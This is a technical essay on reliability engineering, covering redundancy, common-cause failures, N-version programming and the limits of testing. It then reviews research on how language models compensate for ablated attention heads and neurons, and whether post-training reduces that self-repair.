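If a system costs $C_0$ and fails with probability $F_0$, reducing that probability to $F$ raises the cost to $C(F) = C_0 (F_0/F)^a$, where $a$ measures how hard the improvement is. Halving the failure probability raises the cost by 19% if $a$ is 0.25, doubles it if $a$ is 1, and multiplies it by almost six if $a$ is 2.5.

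Jones puts the exponent $a$ between 0.25 and about 2.5. The low figure fits a study of military equipment in which doubling the time between failures added 20% to development costs. A value of 1 fits a rule of thumb among website engineers that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, costs ten times as much. But two defence-system datasets that Jones cites imply exponents of 3.5 and 4.2, well above this range. Jones also found no data on the cost of gradually improving a single system, so for a new technology the exponent is mostly guesswork.

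The model can be used to compare improvement with redundancy. If $N$ independent copies must all fail before the system does, and the system may fail with probability $F_f$, each copy may fail with probability $F_f^{1/N}$. The total cost is then

$$C_N = N\,C_0 \left(\frac{F_0}{F_f^{1/N}}\right)^{a}$$

More copies cost more, but each can be less reliable and therefore cheaper. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the cheapest number of copies:

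$$N = -a \ln F_f$$

If a unit fails 10% of the time, the target is 0.1%, and $a = 1$, improving that unit until it meets the target would cost 100 times the original price. Three copies of the original unit would meet the target for three times the price. Under the formula, the cheapest design is about seven copies of a cruder unit that fails 37% of the time, at 1.9 times the original price. Few engineers would trust a system built from seven units that bad, probably because the units might fail together.

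### When one cause disables both copies

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent components at once. Two pumps, for example, may share a power supply, a batch of faulty seals or a mechanic who fitted both incorrectly. Jones estimates that up to a tenth of all failures in new designs may be common-cause failures, although thorough testing and long use can remove most of them.

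Suppose that 10% of the pump's failures would strike both copies. Each pump fails with probability 0.10, so a shared cause stops both with probability 0.01. Each also fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.09, and the chance that both do so is 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. Adding the two gives the probability that the pair fails:

$$0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181$$

If the pumps' failures were fully independent, the stage would fail with probability 0.01. The second pump still prevents more than four-fifths of the stage's failures, and the system now works with probability 0.923 instead of 0.931.

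A third pump would help much less than the parallel formula implies. If failures were independent, all three pumps would fail with probability 0.001. With the shared cause, the probability is about 0.0107, and no number of extra pumps can bring it below 0.01. Jones notes this floor, but the formula for the cheapest number of copies omits it. If a tenth of the failures in the seven-unit design had a shared cause, the system would fail at least 3.7% of the time, 37 times the target. Engineers often represent a common cause as one more component in series with the redundant ones, which shows why extra copies don't protect against it.

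### A test in which nothing breaks

Compare the original cooling system with the one that has a spare pump, and look only at test runs in which every component works. Both systems cool correctly in every such run, however many there are:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{all components work}) = 1 \text{ for both systems}$$

These runs therefore provide no evidence about which system has the spare pump, just as ordinary test flights could not reveal the aircraft's empty hydraulic line. The system with one pump costs 6 units less, so someone judging by these runs alone would think it the better buy.

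Ordinary use would eventually reveal the difference, because the original system fails about 15% of the time and the duplicated one about 7%. Engineers can find it sooner through fault injection. With one pump switched off, the original system never cools, while the duplicated one still works 84.6% of the time. Benchmarks run only on undamaged language models can also miss a difference in redundancy.

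### Why software is harder

A second pump of the same design is useful because pumps wear out at different times. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that its faults are there from the start and it appears to fail at random only because the inputs vary. Two copies of one program fail on exactly the same inputs, so all of their failures have a common cause, and the second copy protects only against a broken computer.

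The usual remedy is to have separate teams write different programs from the same specification, then choose the output by vote. Researchers first proposed this method, called N-version programming, in 1978. It multiplies the development cost by roughly the number of versions, so for decades it interested mainly people who built safety-critical systems. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with the method again. But voting still improves reliability little if the versions contain the same mistakes. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the gain depends on how far design faults lead to independent failures.

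### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They used a different set of tests for each program because a single set might have removed common faults from all of them.

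Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of another program, which they trusted because it had already been through several million test cases. Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs.

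They used each program's own failure rate, $p_i$, to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input if failures were independent. The probability that none fails is $P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i)$, and the probability that exactly one fails is $P_1 = P_0 \sum_i p_i/(1-p_i)$. What remains is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

If the programs failed independently, a million inputs would produce about 126 shared failures. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more, and rejected the assumption of independence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

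Some pairs of programs were barely redundant. One Irvine program failed on all 323 of the inputs on which one Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. The students at these universities had made similar mistakes without copying from each other. Four of the 27 compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program.

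Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe another reason for shared failures, which applies even if the programmers work in complete isolation. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program ever fails on them, and that on the other 1% each program independently has a 10% chance of failing. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence across all inputs would imply that two programs fail together on one in a million. In fact they fail together on 1% of 1% of inputs, or one in 10,000. More generally, if $\theta$ is the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input, two programs both fail with probability

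$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result. They had tested one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. However, the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program with several of the common faults. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main finding.

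### Failures too rare to test for

If engineers can't assume independence, they could try to measure the whole system's failure rate directly. This works for modest targets, but aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the requirement is not excessive.

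Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so seeing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

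They then considered whether engineers could test until they had removed enough bugs. They extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell as its programmers fixed it. To meet the requirement, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are the ones that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

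Assuming independence would seem to avoid the problem. Suppose three programs vote and each fails once in a million runs. With independent failures, two or more fail together with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours, and the engineers would only have to measure each program's much higher failure rate. But Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the same three programs could fail together anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours. To find the actual rate, the engineers would have to measure the shared failures directly, and these are as rare as the failures they were trying to avoid measuring.

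A long test without shared failures does not establish that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would overestimate the time between system failures by a factor of several hundred. Experiments can therefore refute independence in fairly unreliable systems, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot confirm it in extremely reliable ones.

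Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit using Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates an earlier belief. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another $t$ hours, after $t_0$ hours without a failure, is

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one are only even. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, engineers must already have observed a billion. Engineers who already have good grounds for confidence need less testing, but for very demanding targets, most of their confidence has to come from those grounds rather than from the testing.

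A developer's record is a weak source of such grounds. Even if a method has produced a satisfactory product in all 10 attempts, the same kind of calculation gives it only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time. Extra strength, the traditional protection against uncertainty, also transfers poorly to software. A bridge that has held 40 tonnes should hold 20, because the stress on it varies continuously with load. But software can handle a large input and fail on a smaller one, so passing a harsh test is weaker evidence that it will work under gentler conditions.

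### What redundancy and testing can still achieve

Littlewood and Strigini concluded from the experiments that diverse programs do improve reliability, but by much less than they would if their failures were independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Averaged over all 162 pairs with one program from each university, both programs failed on about 11 in a million. Having a second program therefore removed most of the failures, but the pairs still failed about 30 times as often as the 0.4 in a million that independence would have given.

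A second program can also be useful even if it only reveals a disagreement. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals and switched the lights to red if their results differed. This works where the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson suggested that using more versions might achieve a required reliability if engineers allowed for shared failures in their calculations. They also suggested looking for common mistakes and designing against them, as hardware engineers do, instead of relying on separate teams to differ by chance.

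Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect a failure at the one-in-a-billion level. They thought this of little use for aircraft controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

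They also corrected a common reading of their earlier work, that nobody could prove reliability beyond a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence someone needs. A short program that shuts down a reactor is easier to vouch for than a national air traffic system. They argued that good development practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it fails at a particular low rate. They suggested treating the probability that a program has no faults, which they called the "probability of perfection", as a separate quantity and collecting data on it, for example by recording how often supposedly proven properties turned out to be false.

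Some experts responded to the limits of testing by proposing to drop numerical targets for software, while others argued that software could be certified without proof because proof was impossible. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both positions, because choosing between ways of checking software still requires judging which leads to fewer accidents. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems*, Bishop asked whether the software itself needs to reach such extreme targets, given that testing cannot show that it does. In a June 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong".

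## How do language models compensate for damaged components?

To measure self-repair, researchers need each component's direct effect, which is what it contributes in the intact model, and its total effect, which is the damage that removing it causes.

### Direct and total effects

Because every attention head and neuron adds to the residual stream, the stream after the last layer is the sum of all their outputs and the token's initial representation. The model rescales this sum to a standard size, a step called normalisation, before computing the logits. If researchers hold the scale fixed, the logit of any one token is, apart from a constant, also a sum:

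$$\text{logit} \approx \text{DE}_1 + \text{DE}_2 + \dots + \text{DE}_n$$

The term $\text{DE}_i$ is the direct effect of component $i$, which is how much its own output raises or lowers that token's logit.

The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let the later layers run on the altered stream. In language models, it is often smaller than the direct effect, even though the later components also lose an input they may need.

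### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues described an early example in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. They studied how it completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Three attention heads, called "name movers", do much of the copying that puts the right name into the prediction. When the researchers disabled these heads, others made up for most of the lost performance.

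Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing the three name movers cut this lead only to 2.29, while the direct effect of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers repeated the removal with the backup heads frozen at their outputs from the intact model, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response had been protecting the answer.

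*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled its attention layers one at a time. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer then contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less after an attention layer was disabled. Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the late neurons lowering the logit less.

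This model compensated for damage even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a suspected cause of compensation. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues speculated that ordinary training might occasionally break components and so favour networks that tolerate the loss, but they did not test this. If compensation is an accident of training, developers cannot assume that further training will preserve it.

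### Measuring self-repair one head at a time

McGrath and colleagues used only factual prompts and disabled whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead tested individual heads on a million tokens of the varied text used to train Pythia models, and repeated the test in other model families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as

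$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed partial self-repair, so ablating them still lowered the logit somewhat. The amount of self-repair for a single head varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

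Self-repair can also be negative. If ablating the same head lowered the logit by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3, because later components performed worse without their usual input. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. An average over many tokens combines repair and breakage, so a model with large amounts of both could have the same average as one with little of either. The formula is also not very informative about heads that mainly supply information to later components, since their direct effect is already close to zero.

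### Normalisation and anti-erasure

Some self-repair happens without any later head or neuron responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

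$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale has produced 0.29 of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they meant the figure as a rough indication. The final scaling multiplies the logits of all tokens by the same factor, so it has little or no influence on which token ranks highest. If failure means choosing the wrong token, this self-repair adds almost nothing to the robustness margin.

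The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Disabling the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The formula counts the 0.7 difference as self-repair, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often do much of the compensating. In Llama-7B, they ablated one late head and looked at the 11,008 neurons in the final layer. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensate most change with the text. In a similar test on a small Pythia model, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens.

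They also suggested a broader reason for self-repair, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Perhaps each layer reduces whatever error remains in the prediction carried by the stream. If the head that usually corrects an error is missing, a later head that can correct it may do so instead. This fits the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which also copy names in ordinary text when no head is missing. However, heads with very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be backed up in this way.

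### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that self-repair does have a single explanation. They pointed out that an ordinary ablation tests only one level of damage, so it can't show whether a component switches on when another fails or always adjusts in proportion to the damage. They therefore varied the damage gradually.

Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". The researchers measured how far the average logit of the right answer words exceeded that of the wrong ones. In each model, one or two neurons, which they called the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of this difference.

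Suppose a core neuron has the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the two values and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$ the difference. The researchers set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value and the model is undamaged. At $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the partner statement, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. At $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between these two values and carries no information about whether the statement is true.

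Ordinary ablations also have a dose on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of $2m/\Delta$, which can be very large if the neuron's values on the two statements are close together. The same ablation can therefore disturb the model slightly on one prompt and severely on another.

To see how a later unit responds, Ahmad and colleagues used a nested intervention. They first held the core at a chosen dose. Within that altered model, they then replaced the later unit's value with the one it would have on the partner statement, where the core received the mirror-image dose. If $D(\lambda)$ is the right answer's lead at that dose and $D_r(\lambda)$ is the lead after they also replace unit $r$, the unit's contribution is

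$$E_r(\lambda) = D(\lambda) - D_r(\lambda)$$

A positive contribution supports the right answer. The core is equally disturbed in both measurements, so its own direct loss cancels out. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and weakens along with it. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which supports the right answer more, or opposes it less, as the core's signal weakens.

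One counterweight neuron in Gemma promotes the word "wrong". Its effects on true and false statements summed to −2.1 in the undamaged model (a dose of 1) and +1.1 at a dose of −1, which gives a line with a constant of about −0.5 and a slope of about −1.6. The neuron works against the right answer in the undamaged model. At a dose of −1, the core pushes towards the wrong answer, so opposing the core helps.

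The researchers tested 81 units downstream of the core, mostly single neurons, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Six of the other 13 units narrowly missed the threshold. The researchers had picked units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be different in the rest of the network.

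They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth and gradual, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line, because the new doses lay between the ones already used and the response levels off beyond −1. The slopes seem to reflect the network's structure, since units whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes. The base versions of the four models also contained counterweights.

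Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%. The two figures come from different interventions. Deleting a head tends to shrink the residual stream, while replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily do so.

### A spare part or a standing opposition?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the easing of an opposition that was already present before the damage. It works like a single pump pushing water through a partly closed valve that opens as the pressure drops. When the pump weakens, the flow falls less than an engineer might expect because the valve, which was restricting the flow all along, opens further, not because a spare pump starts.

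If this explanation is right, a component that helps the model compensate for damage can reduce the right answer's lead when the model is undamaged. Further training that weakened this component could therefore leave benchmark scores unchanged or even raise them, while making the model less tolerant of damage. That would be a hidden robustness loss, though these experiments don't show that safety training causes one.

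Researchers can measure a standing opposition in an intact model, but they may be unable to detect an idle spare without disabling part of the model. Gong and colleagues proved this by constructing a case with two components that look identical in every measurement of each one alone in the intact model. When the main component fails, one of them takes over and the other does nothing.

One practical way to find backup heads, which compensate when the main heads are removed, is to measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the main heads working and once without them, and look for heads whose importance grows. In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. For other tasks and groups of heads, the growth in a head's importance was only weakly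 related to how much the head helped after the damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

The backup heads may not be completely idle, however. They had a positive direct effect of 0.57 before anything was disabled, and their response increased as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on this task, and seven of the ten heads they could reach followed it, all with negative slopes. A head can have a negative slope even if it already helps a little in the intact model, as long as it helps more when others weaken. So these heads could meet the formal definition of counterweights and still act partly as spares.

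Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two kinds of compensation separately on the same name task:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, and $H$ is how much the right name's lead actually falls. $R$ is the part recovered because certain heads, which normally suppress the name the model is about to predict, suppress it less. $B$ is the net change in all other components, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. After the researchers disabled ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, the network recovered 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression ($R$) accounted for 0.32, the other components ($B$) for 0.51 and normalisation ($N$) for the rest. $R$ was therefore only about a third of the total, but $B$ may include other components that counteract the prediction less after the damage, so this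 doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues.

### Compensation in larger models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models of different sizes. Removing the same number of heads from each would have damaged them unequally, so they compared the models at the point where disabling heads had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
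|---|---|---|
| Prefers the right name when intact | 99% | 100% |
| Lead of the right name when intact | 4.31 | 4.32 |
| Suppression available for release | about 1.1 | about 0.2 |
| Fall in the lead after a direct loss of 0.5 | −0.05 (a slight rise) | 0.38 |

These two models would score almost the same on an ordinary test of this task, but the smaller one made up for the whole loss and the larger one for only about a quarter of it. Models with nearly the same scores when intact can therefore differ greatly in self-repair. The two are not matched checkpoints, so this comparison is not evidence about the effects of safety training.

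The larger model still had some protection. In a separate test with heavier damage, preventing its most responsive heads from adjusting reduced the lead by a further 0.30 logits. The researchers suggest that compensation in large models may be spread over more heads and partly cancelled by changes elsewhere.

The same trend appeared when the researchers damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. In the smallest Pythia model, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output, compared with 91% in the largest. Models from the OPT family showed a similar increase. These results all come from one task with fixed sentence templates. The researchers also left the suppressing heads undamaged, but in practice rounding could impair those too.

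Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, asked whether one head could do another's job with some outside help. They disabled head $i$, scaled the output of another head $j$ in the same layer up or down, and looked for the scaling that best restored the model's original output. They call the result conditional functional substitutability:

$$S_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{D^{*}_{i \to j}}{D^{\text{drop}}_i}$$

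$D^{\text{drop}}_i$ is how far the model's output probabilities move when head $i$ is disabled, and $D^{*}_{i \to j}$ is how far they still move with the best scaling of head $j$. If the first is 0.10 and the second is 0.06, scaling head $j$ has recovered 40% of the damage.

In Qwen2.5, the best substitute head recovered an average of 27% of the damage in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 32% at 3 billion, 37% at 7 billion and 44% at 14 billion. Larger models have more heads to choose from, which explains some of the increase. But with only two candidates, the average still rose with model size, from 16% to 27%.

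The best substitute also depends on the input. Chen and colleagues tested this on an image classifier. For a typical head, the substitute that was most often the best was the best on only 31% of the images. If language models behave similarly, researchers can't identify a head's substitute once and then just keep checking that it still works.

Greater substitutability may also make a model slightly worse at prediction. Chen and colleagues trained three small language models with the same number of parameters but divided their attention layers into 6, 12 or 24 heads. As the number of heads increased, substitutability rose from 20% to 21% and then 26%, while the prediction error (loss) rose from 3.571 to 3.575 and then 3.578. The loss may have risen because heads that duplicate each other leave less capacity for anything else. However, the differences in loss are tiny, and changing the number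 of heads alters the model in other ways, so the redundancy may not be the cause.

Substitutability describes what someone could still recover after self-repair, so these figures don't measure self-repair itself. The later layers had already responded when the researchers measured $D^{\text{drop}}_i$. The researchers also chose the best scaling by comparing the output with that of the intact model, and a damaged model in use cannot make that comparison. Substitutability can therefore increase with size in Qwen2.5 even though self-repair decreased with size in Pythia. The two studies also used different tasks.

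### From a repaired logit to a robustness margin

Most of these measurements show how much of a given loss reaches the output, not how much damage the model can take before it fails. A loss can reach the output without changing the model's answer. For example, a model whose right answer leads by 4.3 logits will still choose it after losing 0.4.

To measure the self-repair margin, researchers could increase the damage until the model gives a wrong answer, first with the later components free to respond and then with them frozen at the outputs they had in the undamaged model. The margin would be the difference between the two amounts of damage. Gupta and colleagues made a similar comparison, but at a fixed level of damage.

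Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much released suppression could compensate for damage. With no compensation, Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B would each lose their lead once the damaged heads had lost about 4.3 logits of direct contribution. Released suppression can compensate only until the suppression reaches zero. If it were the only response, the threshold would rise to about 5.4 logits in Pythia-410M but only 4.5 in Pythia-12B.

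The researchers disabled so many attention heads in GPT-2 XL that the wrong name would have scored higher than the right one on average if the rest of the network had not compensated. The right name still scored higher. On this task at least, self-repair can prevent a failure as well as reduce a loss in performance.

All the language-model results are about predicting individual tokens, such as a name or the word "true". They don't show how often a damaged model would fail over a long answer, where small errors could accumulate or the model could correct them.

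The same ablation may also damage one checkpoint more than another, which makes them hard to compare. If training has changed a neuron's usual values, setting it to zero could be a small change in one checkpoint and a large one in the other. The checkpoint with the larger change would then lose more performance even if it compensated just as well. Gupta and colleagues met a version of this problem when disabling ten heads removed 1.3 logits of direct contribution from one Pythia model and 3.7 from another. To test whether training has reduced self-repair, researchers need to compare matched checkpoints under equal amounts of damage.

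## Does post-training reduce that compensation?

No published study appears to have made that comparison for safety training. The closest evidence is in an appendix, where Ahmad and colleagues repeated their dose experiment on the base versions of their four models. The counterweights, which oppose the right answer less as the damage increases, restored a smaller share of the lost signal in the post-trained models than in the base models. The absolute amount they restored was usually similar or larger, because the signal was several times stronger after post-training.

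### The same damage before and after post-training

The researchers again damaged the core neurons behind each true-or-false verdict, this time pushing them up to four times as far from their normal values as the opposite statement would. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts and kept only the pairs of statements that both versions judged correctly.

In the table, "instruct" means the version with all of the developer's post-training. The strength of the verdict is roughly the right answer's lead on a true statement plus its lead on the matching false one. The last column shows how much one leading counterweight contributes under the heaviest damage.

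| Model | Strength of verdict (base / instruct) | Share of erased signal restored (base / instruct) | One counterweight's contribution (base / instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8 / 9.8 | 11–13% / 6–9% | 3.79 / 3.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 / 18.9 | 22–27% / 9–10% | 7.15 / 8.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.8 / 12.4 | 24–25% / 8–11% | 1.65 / 3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 / 8.4 | not given | 0.09 / 0.28 |

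The share fell in all three models for which Ahmad and colleagues report it. They give no share for Llama, whose counterweights were by far the weakest. In absolute terms, most of the counterweights they feature contributed as much or more after post-training, although two in Gemma and one in Qwen ended slightly higher in the base version. If the damage erased the same fraction of the verdict in both versions, the instruct versions' counterweights restored about twice as much as the base versions' did in Gemma, two to three times as much in Mistral, and at most 40% more in Qwen.

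The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers calculate them. Elsewhere in the paper, a single neuron in the instruct version of Gemma restores 17% of the erased lead on true statements and 25% on false ones, well above the 6 to 9% in the table. The drop between two versions is therefore more informative than either version's percentage, as long as both are calculated the same way.

### A smaller share of a larger lead

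Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer leads by 2 logits in a base model. Damage removes 1 logit and compensation restores 0.25, leaving a lead of 1.25. In the instruct version, the right answer leads by 10 logits. Damage removes 5 and compensation restores 0.5, leaving a lead of 5.5. Compensation repairs only 10% of the damage in the instruct model, compared with 25% in the base model, but the instruct model is still further from giving a wrong answer.

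Whether it is also harder to break depends on the fault. Let $M$ be the lead in the undamaged model, $L$ the loss before compensation, and $s$ the share restored. The remaining lead is

$$M - (1-s)L$$

and the model fails once $L$ exceeds $M/(1-s)$. If $s$ stays constant as the damage grows, that limit is 2.7 logits for the base model and 11.1 for the instruct model. A fault that removes 3 logits from either one would make only the base model fail.

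However, many faults do more damage where the signal is stronger. If a fault removes a fraction $f$ of the lead, then $L = fM$, and the model fails when

$$f > \frac{1}{1-s}$$

The size of the lead cancels out. The limit is now 1.33 for the base model and 1.11 for the instruct model, so the instruct model fails first. A fraction above 1 means the fault pushes the model towards the wrong answer, as a strong enough dose does. Post-training could also enlarge the lead without making any answer more secure. For example, multiplying every logit by five would increase a lead of 2 to 10, but the model would still choose the same tokens.

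Ahmad and colleagues scale each dose of damage to the core neuron's own values, so the damage is proportional. In the instruct versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the right answer still led on average when the core neurons took their values from the opposite statement, but not when the researchers pushed them twice as far. The comparison with the base versions measures what each counterweight contributes. It doesn't measure the dose at which each version starts to answer wrongly, which would show which version has the larger margin on this task.

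A counterweight can also respond strongly to damage without helping much. When the core neurons of the instruct version of Qwen had their opposite values, its leading counterweight still pushed against the right answer on true statements, and overriding that neuron raised the lead from 1.12 to 1.50. Overriding the leading counterweight lowered the lead from 1.55 to 1.08 in Gemma and from 1.44 to 1.42 in Llama.

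### Why the drop may not be due to safety training

The two versions of each model differ in everything the developer did after pretraining. Instruction tuning alone might explain the lower share, since it teaches models to give the short, definite answers this task requires. The experiment also covers only one task and reads the answer from a single token.

Ahmad and colleagues left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from an instruct model's reply, so both versions received identical text. People normally use instruct models with these markers, and the models may compensate differently when the markers are present.

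The researchers had also identified the core neurons and the featured counterweights in the instruct models. A base model may have other counterweights that nobody measured, in which case its true share is higher and the drop is larger than the table shows. But the chosen core neurons may also matter less in the base model. Damaging them would then erase less of the signal, and even a modest response would restore a large share of what was lost.

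Keeping only the statements that both versions answered correctly probably favours the base models. For Llama, this left 240 pairs, compared with 532 when only the instruct version had to be right. The comparison leaves out many statements that the base version got wrong even without damage.

### Rounding errors and random noise

Other researchers have perturbed whole models at different stages of training. Their tests show whether a model tolerates less damage overall at later stages, but they don't isolate self-repair.

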